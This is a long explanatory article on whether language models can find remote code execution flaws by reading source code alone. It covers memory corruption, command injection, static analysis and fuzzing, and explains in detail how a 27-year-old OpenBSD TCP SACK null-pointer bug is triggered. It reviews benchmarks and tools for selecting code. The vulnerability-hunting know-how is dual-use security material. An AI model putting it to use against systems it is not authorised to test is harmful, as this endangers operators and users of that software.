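# Can language models find remote code execution vulnerabilities by reading source code alone?

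## What the question asks, and what counts as source code alone

Remote code execution (RCE) means that an attacker uses a network to run code of their choice on a machine. In the worst cases, the attacker does not need an account on it. The code runs with the rights of the program under attack, so someone who takes over a web server this way can do whatever the server could do, and can then look for another flaw that gives control of the whole machine. People who hunt for such vulnerabilities can study the program's source code, which is the text its programmers wrote, and the running program itself.

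Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and code to continue the text they are given, are now used to look for software vulnerabilities. Most of their publicised discoveries came from systems that could run the program as well as read it, so it is unclear how much the reading contributed. The question is whether a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, can find a remote code execution (RCE) vulnerability from the source code alone, and whether it can then tell if an attacker could use it. "Find" and "source code alone" can each mean several things, and much of the disagreement about the answer comes from mixing up those meanings.

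### Two routes to running an attacker's code

One route to remote code execution is memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Languages such as C and C++ require the programmer to keep track of how long each block of memory is and when it has been freed. Suppose a server sets aside a 512-byte buffer for an incoming message and copies in a 600-byte message without checking its length. The extra bytes overwrite whatever is next to the buffer. *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, lists corrupted data, exposed secrets, a crash, and unauthorized code execution as possible results. Many overflows never lead to code execution, which becomes possible when the overwritten memory helps determine which instruction the processor runs next.

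In the other route, untrusted data reaches an operation meant to run commands or code, and no memory rule is broken. *Eliminating OS Command Injection Vulnerabilities*, an alert from CISA and the FBI, gives the example of a program that creates a folder under a name the user supplies. If the program pastes that name into an operating system command, the system may treat part of the name as a further command. Calling the programming language's own folder-creation function avoids this, because the function treats the input only as a name. The agencies issued the alert after attackers had used flaws of this type to run code, without logging in, on devices at the edge of organisations' networks. Unsafe deserialization is a similar flaw, in which a program rebuilds live objects from untrusted bytes.

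Both routes rank high in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a yearly ranking from the organisation that catalogues types of software weakness. Writing past the bounds of a buffer is fifth, using memory after freeing it seventh, operating-system command injection ninth, code injection tenth and deserialization fifteenth. The list also gives the number of vulnerabilities of each type in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Command injection has 20, more than any other entry, compared with 14 for use after free and 12 for out-of-bounds writes. Many tests cover only memory corruption, so they leave out the type with the most vulnerabilities known to have been exploited.

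### Reading a program and running it

Static analysis examines code without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the program and observes what happens. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares a static scanner to a human code reviewer, since both reason about the code as written. A scanner can consider code that no test has reached. But almost all scanners raise some false alarms, and they usually cannot tell whether a weakness is a real vulnerability or is neutralised elsewhere in the application. Dynamic testing raises few or no false alarms, because it reports a problem only when something visibly goes wrong. But nobody can run a program on every possible input, so a clean test run is weak evidence that the program has no vulnerabilities.

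A language model that reads source code is doing static analysis. It may be far better at this than older scanners, but like them, it works without observing what the code does when it runs.

Fuzzing, the most widely used dynamic technique for finding security flaws, means running a program on very many generated inputs and checking for failures. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines it as executing a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond its expected inputs. Because only a tiny fraction of those inputs cause failures, a fuzzer needs an automatic way to detect the failures. The paper calls this an oracle, a program that determines whether an execution violates a specific security policy. Early fuzzers used the crudest policy, that the program must not crash. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, a memory error detector that developers compile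 into the program, also catches out-of-bounds accesses and uses of freed memory, including some that would not cause a crash.

The choice of oracle can change a score considerably. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, gave GPT-4 Turbo memory corruption puzzles from Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. The model saw the source file and had to answer with an input that would crash the program. With one attempt per puzzle, it scored 0.16 out of 1. When Glazunov and Brand compiled the same puzzles with AddressSanitizer and left the prompt unchanged, the score rose to 0.32 because AddressSanitizer detected more of the memory errors that the model's answers triggered.

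An oracle of this kind checks a program's execution, so a system that never runs the program can't use one. A fuzzer that finds a failure already has a proof of concept, meaning an input or program that triggers the flaw when run, because it has the input that caused the failure. A system that only reads the code has to write a proof of concept from its understanding of the code, and it can't test whether the result works.

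### Four levels of access

A system's abilities depend on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model code, tools, instructions and storage. A model that works through a series of steps with such tools is called an agent. The setups in use fall into four levels.

| Access | What the model can do | What it lacks | Source-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only prompt | Read the code that someone placed in its prompt | Tools, and any code left out of the prompt | Yes |
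| Read-only agent | Search a repository (a project's full set of files) and open what it likes | Any way to run the program | Yes |
| Execution-enabled agent | Read the files, and build, run and debug the program | Often, the exact setup of a real deployment | No |
| Live system without source | Send requests to a running service and study the replies | The source code | No |

Source-only work includes both the text-only prompt and the read-only agent, because neither runs the program. Tools for testing live systems, such as web application scanners, look for hints in the running service's behaviour instead of its source. Black and colleagues give the example of an internal table name appearing in an error message.

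Reports often blur these levels, usually without meaning to mislead. One reason is that an agent with every tool still spends much of its time reading. Naptime, the system Glazunov and Brand built, had a code browser for moving around the source, a Python interpreter for calculations, and a debugger for running the target program and inspecting its state. A report on a Naptime run could accurately say that "the model analysed the code and found the bug" without mentioning the debugger.

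Comparisons between levels also tend to change several things at once. On CyberSecEval 2's buffer overflow puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in Meta's original text-only test and 1.00 with Naptime, which let it run the program. Naptime also let the model reason over as many as 16 steps, while the original prompt demanded a bare answer with no written reasoning. The 1.00 counted the best of ten attempts; with one attempt each, Glazunov and Brand measured 0.02 in the text-only test and 0.71 with Naptime. That gap is still very large, but an unknown part of it comes from the extra room for reasoning. These models are also from 2024, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

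Staged pipelines are a third source of confusion. In a common arrangement, one agent reads a project file by file and lists suspected flaws, often hundreds of them. Other agents then run the program to see which of the suspect lines they can reach and which they can make fail. In a sense, reading found the flaws confirmed this way, but it also produced all the unconfirmed suspicions, and only running the program distinguished between them.

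A workable rule is that a model has used source code alone if no result from running the target program reached it, or helped to choose among its answers, before it made its report. Researchers can still run the answers afterwards to grade them. But if they collect twenty answers, run them all and keep the one that crashes the program, the result doesn't count, because running the program helped select the answer. The model can use a Python interpreter for arithmetic, as long as it doesn't run the target program.

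### Four claims inside one sentence

"The model found an RCE vulnerability" can stand for any of four claims. Take the server with the 512-byte buffer again.

- Suspicion: this line copies a message without checking its length.
- Reachability: a message from the network can arrive at this line while it is still too long.
- Exploitability: on a real, deployed system, the overflow would let an attacker run code, and would not merely crash the server.
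- Proof: here is an input, and when someone runs the program on it, the predicted thing happens.

Each can be true when the next is false. Software suppliers encounter this so often that a working group under CISA defined standard categories for it in *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022). Suppliers use them to explain why a product that contains a known flaw is not affected by it. In one of the group's examples, applications contained Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, but used the library only to generate random numbers. They never called the faulty code, so the flaw was present but unreachable. In another example, the code does run, but only when hardware malfunctions, which an attacker cannot influence.

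A separate category covers flaws that an attacker can reach and trigger but cannot exploit because of a mitigation, which is a defence that makes a flaw harder to exploit. The working group's example is a device with a vulnerable file-sharing service behind a built-in firewall that the user cannot alter. The group notes that such verdicts rest on expert analysis of how the code is structured. A good reader could supply that analysis from the source alone, but the firewall's settings may not appear anywhere in the service's source. Exploitability therefore has to be judged separately, partly on facts outside the code. The verdicts are also provisional, because attackers often chain several flaws together and the group left chains that involve unknown flaws out of its scope.

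A system that only reads source code cannot prove by itself that a vulnerability is real. It can write a proof of concept, but someone else must run it to find out whether it works. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines a fake vulnerability report sent to curl, the data-transfer program Stenberg founded. The fake report named a function that did not exist and included an invented debugger session and a crash that never happened.

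*A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covered 227 studies published up to June 2025 and found that researchers most commonly set the task as classification. In its simplest form, the model labels a piece of code as vulnerable or not. A model can score well on that task without being able to tell whether an attacker could reach the code. Stenberg made a similar distinction in October 2026, when he said AI is "great at finding bugs" and "still weak at understanding security context". His view comes from maintaining one project, but few people have read more of these reports.

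A confirmed vulnerability usually does not allow RCE, so the number of vulnerabilities AI has found is not the number of RCE vulnerabilities it has found. In the first half of 2026, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for the project. Yet every vulnerability found in curl over the last few years had been rated low or medium in severity, and the most recent high-severity one dated from October 2023.

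### Why the answer matters

Plenty of code is hard for an outside reviewer to run. It may need hardware the reviewer does not own, or it may be part of an unfinished program. Fuzzing usually requires a harness, which is extra software that feeds inputs to the code under test. Black and colleagues note that fuzzing takes heavy computation and works best at scale. AddressSanitizer typically halves a program's speed. Reading requires only the source files, so if it were enough to find these vulnerabilities, reviewers could check far more software. Attackers could too, since they have access to many of the same models.

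But wrong reports mostly burden other people. Stenberg estimates that assessing one report takes hours to days. Before 2025, somewhat more than 15% of the reports sent to curl were real vulnerabilities. In 2025, amid many AI-written submissions, the share fell below 5%, and at the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the junk reports had gone, the share was back at 15 or 16%, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. The curl figures can't show whether the tools had become better at reading code or had started to run the program before reporting, since reporters rarely say which tool they used.

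Other projects have fared worse. Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source reward programme after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google was offering rewards and curl no longer was, which fits Stenberg's suspicion that money attracts invalid reports, though two cases are weak evidence. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects now rank burnout as their top concern.

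Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team of the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the bottleneck has moved from finding potential issues to working out which ones are real. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that a pilot project by GitHub and Microsoft began with thousands of raw AI findings and ended with 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Those findings had to be sorted, but the drop is not a rate of false alarms, because duplicates and harmless bugs may account for part of it.

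## What a reader must work out to find such a flaw

The faulty line behind a vulnerability often looks ordinary and becomes dangerous only when combined with facts from elsewhere in the program. Someone who only reads the code has to collect those facts and work out whether together they make the line dangerous.

A 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, illustrates the kind of reasoning needed to find an RCE vulnerability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the bug in full and describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found it. The bug allows a remote crash but not code execution. Mythos Preview was working as an execution-enabled agent, so the discovery does not show what a model can do by reading alone.

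### The OpenBSD bug

TCP, which carries much of the internet's traffic, numbers the bytes that one computer sends another, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive. An option called selective acknowledgement (SACK) lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges of bytes, so the sender resends only the missing ones. OpenBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps a list of "holes", which are ranges it has sent but the receiver has not yet acknowledged. When a new SACK range arrives, the kernel goes through the list and shrinks or deletes the holes that the range covers. If the range also reveals a new gap beyond the last hole, the kernel adds a hole to the end of the list.

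The code checked that the end of the range lay within the data already sent, but it did not check the start. This is usually harmless, since acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10. But when the kernel adds a hole, it writes through a pointer to the last hole in the list. If the same range has just deleted the only hole, that pointer is null, meaning it points to nothing, and the write crashes the machine.

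In ordinary arithmetic this can't happen, because the range would have to start at or below the hole's start to delete the hole, and above the highest byte acknowledged so far, which lies beyond the hole, to add a new one. But TCP's sequence numbers have 32 bits and wrap round to zero after the largest value. The kernel compares two of them by subtracting and checking the sign of the result, which works only while they are less than 2^31 (about two billion) apart. With no check on the range's start, an attacker can place it further away than that.

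The effect is easier to follow with 8-bit numbers, where sequence numbers run from 0 to 255 and signed results from −128 to 127. Suppose the hole starts at 10, the highest acknowledged byte is 20, and the attacker's range starts at 142.

- 142 − 10 = 132, which is too big for a signed 8-bit number and wraps to −124. The result is negative, so 142 counts as below 10 and the kernel deletes the hole.
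- 142 − 20 = 122, which fits. The result is positive, so 142 counts as above 20 and the kernel tries to add a hole.

Only about ten of the 256 possible values pass both tests. In the 32-bit original, the number of such values is roughly the distance between the hole's start and the highest acknowledged byte. If that distance were 10,000 bytes, a random start would pass both tests about once in 430,000 tries, so a fuzzer choosing values at random would rarely trigger the crash.

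OpenBSD (2026) fixed the bug in March with a check on the start value and a test that the pointer is not null. Until then, a comment in the code described the last hole as "not NULL". Check Point Research had quoted those lines, including the comment, in an advisory about a different flaw in the same function, one that let an attacker slow the machine down.

To find the bug by reading, someone has to put together these facts:

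- The other computer, and so an attacker, chooses the start value.
- The code checks the end of the range but not the start.
- One range can delete the only hole in the list.
- The pointer to the last hole is then null.
- The code that adds a hole uses the pointer without testing it.
- The comparison can give wrong answers for numbers 2^31 or more apart.
- A single start value can meet the condition for deleting a hole and the condition for adding one.

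Most of these are easy to confirm, and nearly all of them are in one function, so they could have fit in a text-only prompt. None is a vulnerability by itself, and the hard part is recognizing that they matter together.

### The steps of the reasoning

The reader usually starts by finding where attacker-controlled data enters the program. In the OpenBSD case it arrives in a network packet, but a web application may have hundreds of entry points. The reader must also recognise the dangerous operation that the data reaches. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (Wang, Xu and Asokan, 2026) describes a Python application that passes a file path from a web request to a library function that opens the file. The established static analysers CodeQL and Bandit miss the flaw because they have no record that this function reads files. This flaw exposes files and does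 not run code, but command injection follows the same pattern, with a system command in place of the file operation.

Between those two points, the reader follows the data through calls. A value's name may change at each call, or the value may be stored in an object until code in another file reads it. Which function a call reaches can also depend on values that exist only at run time. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) tests the task of working out from source code which functions call which, using 10,583 real programs. The answers come from recorded runs, which can confirm that a call happened but can't rule out calls that those runs never reached.

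A check in the code may guarantee less than its name suggests. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, an article on combining language models with exact checking tools, describes a flaw in Little CMS, a colour-management library. One function compares an image's pixel format with its colour space, which normally ensures that both have the same number of channels. But a wildcard format passes without comparison, so an attacker can make the library record 13 channels for a colour space that has one. Nothing fails until much later, when a function in another file loops 13 times over a buffer meant for a 4-byte pixel and reads past its end. A reader who noted "channel counts match" after the check would have no reason to look at the loop again. This is one argument for storing such conclusions outside the model, where something else can test them.

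A reader must also track how objects change state over time. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a use-after-free bug as a sequence in which the program allocates a block of memory, frees it, and then uses it. If two pointers refer to the same block, freeing it through one makes the other unsafe too. In the paper's example, a function evicts an entry from a cache. According to a comment beside an early call, that call removes the entry, but it only removes the key from an index. The function frees the entry a few lines later and then reads its name for a log message. A language model correctly reported a use after free but attributed it to the wrong line because it relied on the comment.

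When threads run concurrently, a reader must also work out which orders of events cause a failure. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) gives an example in which two threads each add a value to a shared stack. Both read the empty stack and prepare a one-item list, and one of them installs its list. The other thread should now find that the stack has changed and start again. Because of a one-word mistake, it compares the stack with a fresh reading instead of its earlier one, so the comparison succeeds and the second list overwrites the first. Triggering the failure often took more than a thousand runs on the researchers' machine. Reading has an advantage here because a reader can choose the order of events that causes the failure. One of the bugs a model found in ksmbd, a file server inside the Linux kernel, also depends on threads sharing an object.

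Finally, the reader must decide whether any input can satisfy the path condition, the set of facts that must all hold for the program to take a given route. In the OpenBSD bug, the condition can hold only because the numbers wrap, so a reader who forgets this will think the bug is impossible. In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 445 pairs of problems related to this step. In one problem of each pair, the model predicts what a program does with a given input, and in the other, it changes the input so that the program behaves in a specified way. Most benchmarks include only prediction, though someone looking for a vulnerability spends much of their time working backwards from a bad outcome to an input.

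### Why no method settles every case

No method can carry out these steps correctly for all programs. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will write past the end of a buffer. If we added a deliberate overflow as the last instruction of a program with no such error, the overflow would happen only if the original program finished. The checker would therefore reveal whether any such program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that in general. Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs do, except properties that all programs share or that none has. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) concludes that automated reasoning about software generally has to approximate.

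The theorem applies to people and fuzzers as much as to language models, so it is not an argument against any one of them. It also does not rule out settling the question for a particular program, which is often possible.

Conventional analysers approximate in two ways. An over-approximating analyser considers every possible execution and some impossible ones. If it finds no error, the program has none of the type it looks for. But some of its warnings will concern impossible executions, and *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023) notes that programmers distrust tools with many false alarms. An under-approximating analyser considers only some of the possible executions and no impossible ones, so the errors it finds are real, but it misses others.

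On the OpenBSD code, an over-approximating analyser that ignored how the two comparisons relate would correctly warn that the pointer might be null, but it would probably raise the same warning at many harmless lines. An analyser that treated sequence numbers as ordinary integers would find the two conditions contradictory and give no warning. A fuzzer, which under-approximates, would report the crash only after hitting one of the rare start values.

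Analysers in everyday use tend to compromise, so they miss some bugs and raise some false alarms. CodeQL has nearly 500 handwritten rules yet finds less than a quarter of bugs in practice, according to research that Wang and colleagues cite. Broader rules bring more false alarms. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, CodeQL did not recognise a call to a function named `allowed_file` as a safeguard.

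A language model can guess what `allowed_file` is for. Wang and colleagues used this ability in a tool for Python web applications that reads only source code. A conventional analyser steps through the code and sends a language model a query of about 200 tokens (word fragments) at each operation. The model describes the value in plain words, such as "file path from user". On a set of known vulnerabilities and their patched versions, 87% of the tool's reports were correct. In 103 open-source projects, it found 15 potential new vulnerabilities, nine of which developers confirmed.

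But the guess about intent can be wrong, since a function named `allowed_file` might allow everything. A language model's reading is neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation, so it can miss real bugs and report false ones.

Moine and colleagues propose that the model supply, with each bug report, a proof that the faulty behaviour can occur, which a proof assistant checks mechanically. The checked proof establishes that the bug is real, whereas someone must normally run a proof of concept to find out. In their tests, an agent certified deliberately planted concurrency bugs for less than a dollar each on average. It also found and certified two previously unknown bugs in an OCaml library. The method currently covers only part of the OCaml language, in a simplified model of how threads share memory. A similar proof about a large C server would need a formal model of C and of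 the system around the server.

### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose that finding a bug takes n independent steps, that a model gets each one right with probability p, and that one mistake spoils the result. The chance of getting every step right is then p^n. For 20 steps, that chance is about 0.36 if the model is 95% accurate per step, and about 0.82 if it is 99% accurate.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show how long a chain a model can complete with probability s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 14 steps at 95% per-step accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The last gain in accuracy, of less than one percentage point, makes the chain ten times longer. This may partly explain why models seemed to become able to find intricate bugs quite suddenly, though the formula is too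 simple to establish that.

It assumes that accuracy stays constant and that a model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested this by having models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, a task that needs no insight. When models answered without reasoning first, their accuracy fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one turn, while DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four. Adding numbers is much simpler than reading a kernel, so these step counts don't apply to code.

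A model can also recheck a step, which would make the chain more reliable than p^n suggests, but how much this helps is unclear. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of four small open models. On grade-school problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models still gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases, even though the error remained in their written reasoning. But when a model's own, unaltered reasoning ended in a wrong result, its final answer was right at most about one time in nine. That figure leaves out any mistakes the models corrected while still reasoning, so it understates self-correction.

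*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) finds that roughly 85–95% of models' rechecks only confirm the earlier step. Most of those steps may have been right, so this figure alone doesn't show that rechecking is useless. The worry is that the same misunderstanding can affect both the original step and the recheck. For example, a model that relies on the "not NULL" comment the first time may well rely on it again.

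Repeated attempts also raise the chance of finding a flaw. If one attempt succeeds with probability 0.36, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds with probability 0.89. Carlini and colleagues ran their system on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. But extra attempts also produce more wrong reports, and a source-only system has no oracle to filter them out.

### How well models follow a program they cannot run

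In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), models received a program's source and an input in a text-only prompt and had to predict the exact output. The 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly programming contest solutions. Each case pairs a short run with a longer run of the same program. For the longer run, models also had to give the values of selected variables partway through a loop and just after it.

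| Model and setting | Output, short run | Output, longer run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
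| Qwen3.8 27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

Models do far better when they reason before answering, so we can learn little about current models from older results where models answered directly. Longer runs are harder even with reasoning. In 2,397 matched Python comparisons, models were right only on the shorter input 528 times and only on the longer input 147 times. The longer inputs also changed which branches the program took and how large its answers were, so length may not be the whole cause. Programs with more branches were not consistently harder. Models almost always failed on one routine from NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning correctly answered 6 of 120 questions about it, and the other models none.

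These scores are an imperfect guide to finding vulnerabilities. A few inequalities are enough to find the OpenBSD bug, without simulating a thousand passes through a loop. But a bug hunter has to find the relevant code and invent the input, whereas the benchmark supplies a complete program and a specific input.

To find the OpenBSD bug, a reader must apply an unfamiliar rule exactly, because the kernel's "less than" is not the ordinary one. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tested a similar skill in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. They gave open-source models the formal rules of a small C-like language and asked them to predict whether a program would run successfully or stop with an error, such as a division by zero. In some versions, the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that a plus sign meant subtraction. The models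 did especially poorly on these, often falling back on the usual meanings. They also did worse on longer and more complex programs.

Making a model write out its reasoning in a fixed form seems to help. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) required agents that read code without running it to list their premises and trace each path before drawing a conclusion. The study reports that their accuracy at judging whether two code changes have the same effect rose from 78% to 88% on selected examples, and reached 93% on changes that AI agents had written for real projects. These are good results, but deciding whether two known changes match is easier than searching a whole program for an unknown flaw.

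Results from vulnerability reports are less favourable. Hu and colleagues gave models vulnerable and patched versions of C functions in a text-only prompt. On 64 pairs with use-after-free bugs, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right verdict 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It named the correct type of flaw in only 13% of the vulnerable functions. In a larger test, six other models had to record their reasoning in a structured form, which the researchers checked automatically. Mistakes about how an object's state changed appeared in 39% of records with a correct verdict and 39% of those with an incorrect one.

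The correct verdicts did not come with fewer mistakes in the recorded steps, as they should have if the verdicts had depended on those steps. Some of the mistakes may have been harmless omissions, and the required format may have caused others. Still, the result fits the researchers' explanation that models often recognise a suspicious pattern first and build the reasoning around it. Of the 1,468 functions that all six models assessed, every model wrongly called the same 103 vulnerable.

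The models did poorly partly because the prompt left out code they needed. To decide whether a program ever releases a resource, such as an open file, a reader may have to look at functions beyond the one in the prompt. On this type of flaw, the models flagged 75% of the vulnerable functions and 73% of the safe ones, so their verdicts barely distinguished the two. Some of their records included release operations that did not exist in the source.

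## How systems choose and store the code a model reads

A model can miss a flaw if its prompt leaves out a function it needs, but few projects fit in a prompt whole. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and the largest in common use hold about a million tokens. *The Augmented Auditor* (Tellier and Vincent, 2026) equates that to roughly 3.5 MB of raw code. The kernel file server ksmbd would fit, since *slice* (noperator) counts 26,400 lines and about 204,000 tokens in it. *Code-Augur* (2026) ran its bug-finding system on Wireshark, a network analyser with 2.1 million lines, which would need about 16 million tokens at the same number of tokens per line.

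The scaffold therefore has to select which code the model reads. This selection also matters for projects that would fit in the context window, because models can do worse on long prompts well before the window is full.

### How performance changes as the prompt grows

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines effective context length as the largest context at which a model still meets a set standard of reliability on a given kind of work. This can be much shorter than the advertised window. In 2024, researchers found that models used information in the middle of a long input less well than information at either end, an effect they called "lost in the middle". A 2025 test of nine models, which are now old, found that their performance on code declined substantially beyond 32,000 tokens, although their windows ranged from 128,000 to a million. They were weakest at understanding how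 units of code relate to each other, which matters a great deal for finding vulnerabilities.

Newer results are better. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. It gave each model one score for inputs up to 128,000 tokens and another for inputs up to a million. The second score was 24.3% lower on average, with drops from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Scores for finding evidence in documents fell most, while scores for understanding code fell relatively little in nearly all models.

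The code test may be too forgiving, because part of it consists of multiple-choice questions about a repository. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked models the same 114 questions about Java projects, with and without answer options, at lengths from 32,000 to about a million tokens. With options, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.1% at both the shortest and longest lengths. Without them, its score rose from 64.0% at the shortest length to a peak of 73.7% at 128,000 tokens, then fell to 53.5% at the longest. Some of this variation is probably chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely declined. The results without options are more relevant to finding vulnerabilities, because bug hunters don't have a list of answers to choose from.

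When Maharaj and colleagues placed the relevant code at the start, middle or end of the input, most models did best when it was at the end. *SoK* (2025) found that a flaw's position within a single function made no significant difference. Neither paper reproduced the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models tend to miss information in the middle of a long input.

The number of reasoning steps may matter as much as the length of the prompt. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on questions with two possible answers that required increasingly long chains of deduction. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to a depth of 16 and declined at 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell sharply between depths of 14 and 16 and ended near chance. The prompts stayed well within the models' context windows, but they grew along with the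 chains, so the test can't fully separate the effect of more steps from that of longer prompts.

Several tests have simply given models more code. In *RepoReasoner* (2026), going from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens of repository code raised one small model's accuracy at predicting a program's output from 36.0% to 40.3%, but lowered the accuracy of a version specialised for code from 40.4% to 37.8%. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), code from related functions did not consistently help models detect vulnerabilities. Only three of 12 comparisons in C were statistically significant, and all three favoured less code. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test may have contained only vulnerable functions, in which case a model could get a perfect score by flagging every function. The best models' overall accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines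 precision and recall) are consistent with each other only if the models never correctly cleared a safe function.

Relevant code does help, but it may be a small part of the code connected to a function. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identifies the statements that matter for 1,000 known vulnerabilities, mostly in C and C++. It gives the example of a real flaw from an earlier benchmark, in which a function that fetches news headers calls a helper function to allocate memory. The helper returns a null pointer if the requested size is zero, and the first function then uses that pointer. A reader who sees only the first function can't know that the helper may return a null pointer. But the first function has 67 direct callers and callees, and 66 of them are irrelevant to the flaw.

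Across the 1,000 vulnerabilities in ChainVul, the relevant code had a median length of about 2,200 tokens. Supplying whole files, or every function one or two calls away, made the context 3 to 100 times larger and still missed more of the key statements. In about 60% of cases, some of the relevant code was outside the parts the patch changed. Adding it raised models' F1 scores on those cases by 7.5 to 13 points. Sun and colleagues could select code this precisely because they had the patch and a description of each flaw, which a system looking for unknown flaws would not have.

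### Ways of selecting code

One approach starts where outside input enters the program and follows the calls from there. In *OpenAnt*, Korda and Evron (2026) built and evaluated an open-source tool of the same name that works this way. The tool first lists every function in a repository and records which functions call which. It then uses markers in the code and typical parameter names to find entry points, such as functions that handle web requests or read files. It keeps every function that a chain of calls can reach from an entry point and discards the rest. Each remaining function becomes a unit for analysis, bundled with the functions it calls, up to three levels deep. These steps don't use a language model.

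The filter left 2,281 of 64,132 functions across eight projects (a 96.4% reduction) and 390 of 15,232 in OpenSSL (97.4%). Korda and Evron report that the whole analysis cost $1,461 and estimate that it would have cost about $23,700 without the filter. A model then explored the remaining functions and passed on the 586 it judged exposed to outside input. Later stages look for flaws, simulate an attacker and finally run the program, so only the earlier part of OpenAnt works from source code alone.

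The 97% figure measures how much code the filter removes, but Korda and Evron do not report how many vulnerabilities it removes with it. That number could be large. OpenAnt kept only 89 of 13,818 functions in Rails, a framework for building web applications. Much of a framework's code receives outside input through the applications that use it, and the Rails repository does not contain those applications. C programs pose another difficulty because they often call functions through pointers, which are hard to resolve from the source. If the filter wrongly discards a function, no later stage will analyse it as a possible target.

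The units can also lack context, because they include the functions that the target calls but not the ones that call it. In the Little CMS flaw described earlier, the loop that overran its buffer looked harmless unless the reader knew about a faulty check in another file. A unit built around that loop would not include the check, so the model would have to search for it.

Slicing starts from a particular value and keeps only the code that affects it. For the server that copies a message into a 512-byte buffer, a slice for the length of the copy would include the line that reads the length from the network, any arithmetic on it, and the conditions that decide whether the copy happens. It would leave out logging and the code that handles unrelated fields of the message. The slice can be very short, but the slicer has to determine which pointers refer to the same memory, and if it gets this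 wrong, it may drop the line that makes the flaw possible.

A related approach searches for dangerous patterns and gives the model only the matches. Tellier and Vincent, of the security company Synacktiv, use CodeQL, which turns source code into a database that analysts can query. A plain text search for a function that runs commands also returns comments and log messages that mention it, while a CodeQL query returns only the actual calls. However, the query must specify which functions are dangerous, and every language and library has its own functions for deserialization, a common route to RCE. Analysts can add missing functions to CodeQL's lists, but if nobody does, the model never receives the code paths that lead to them.

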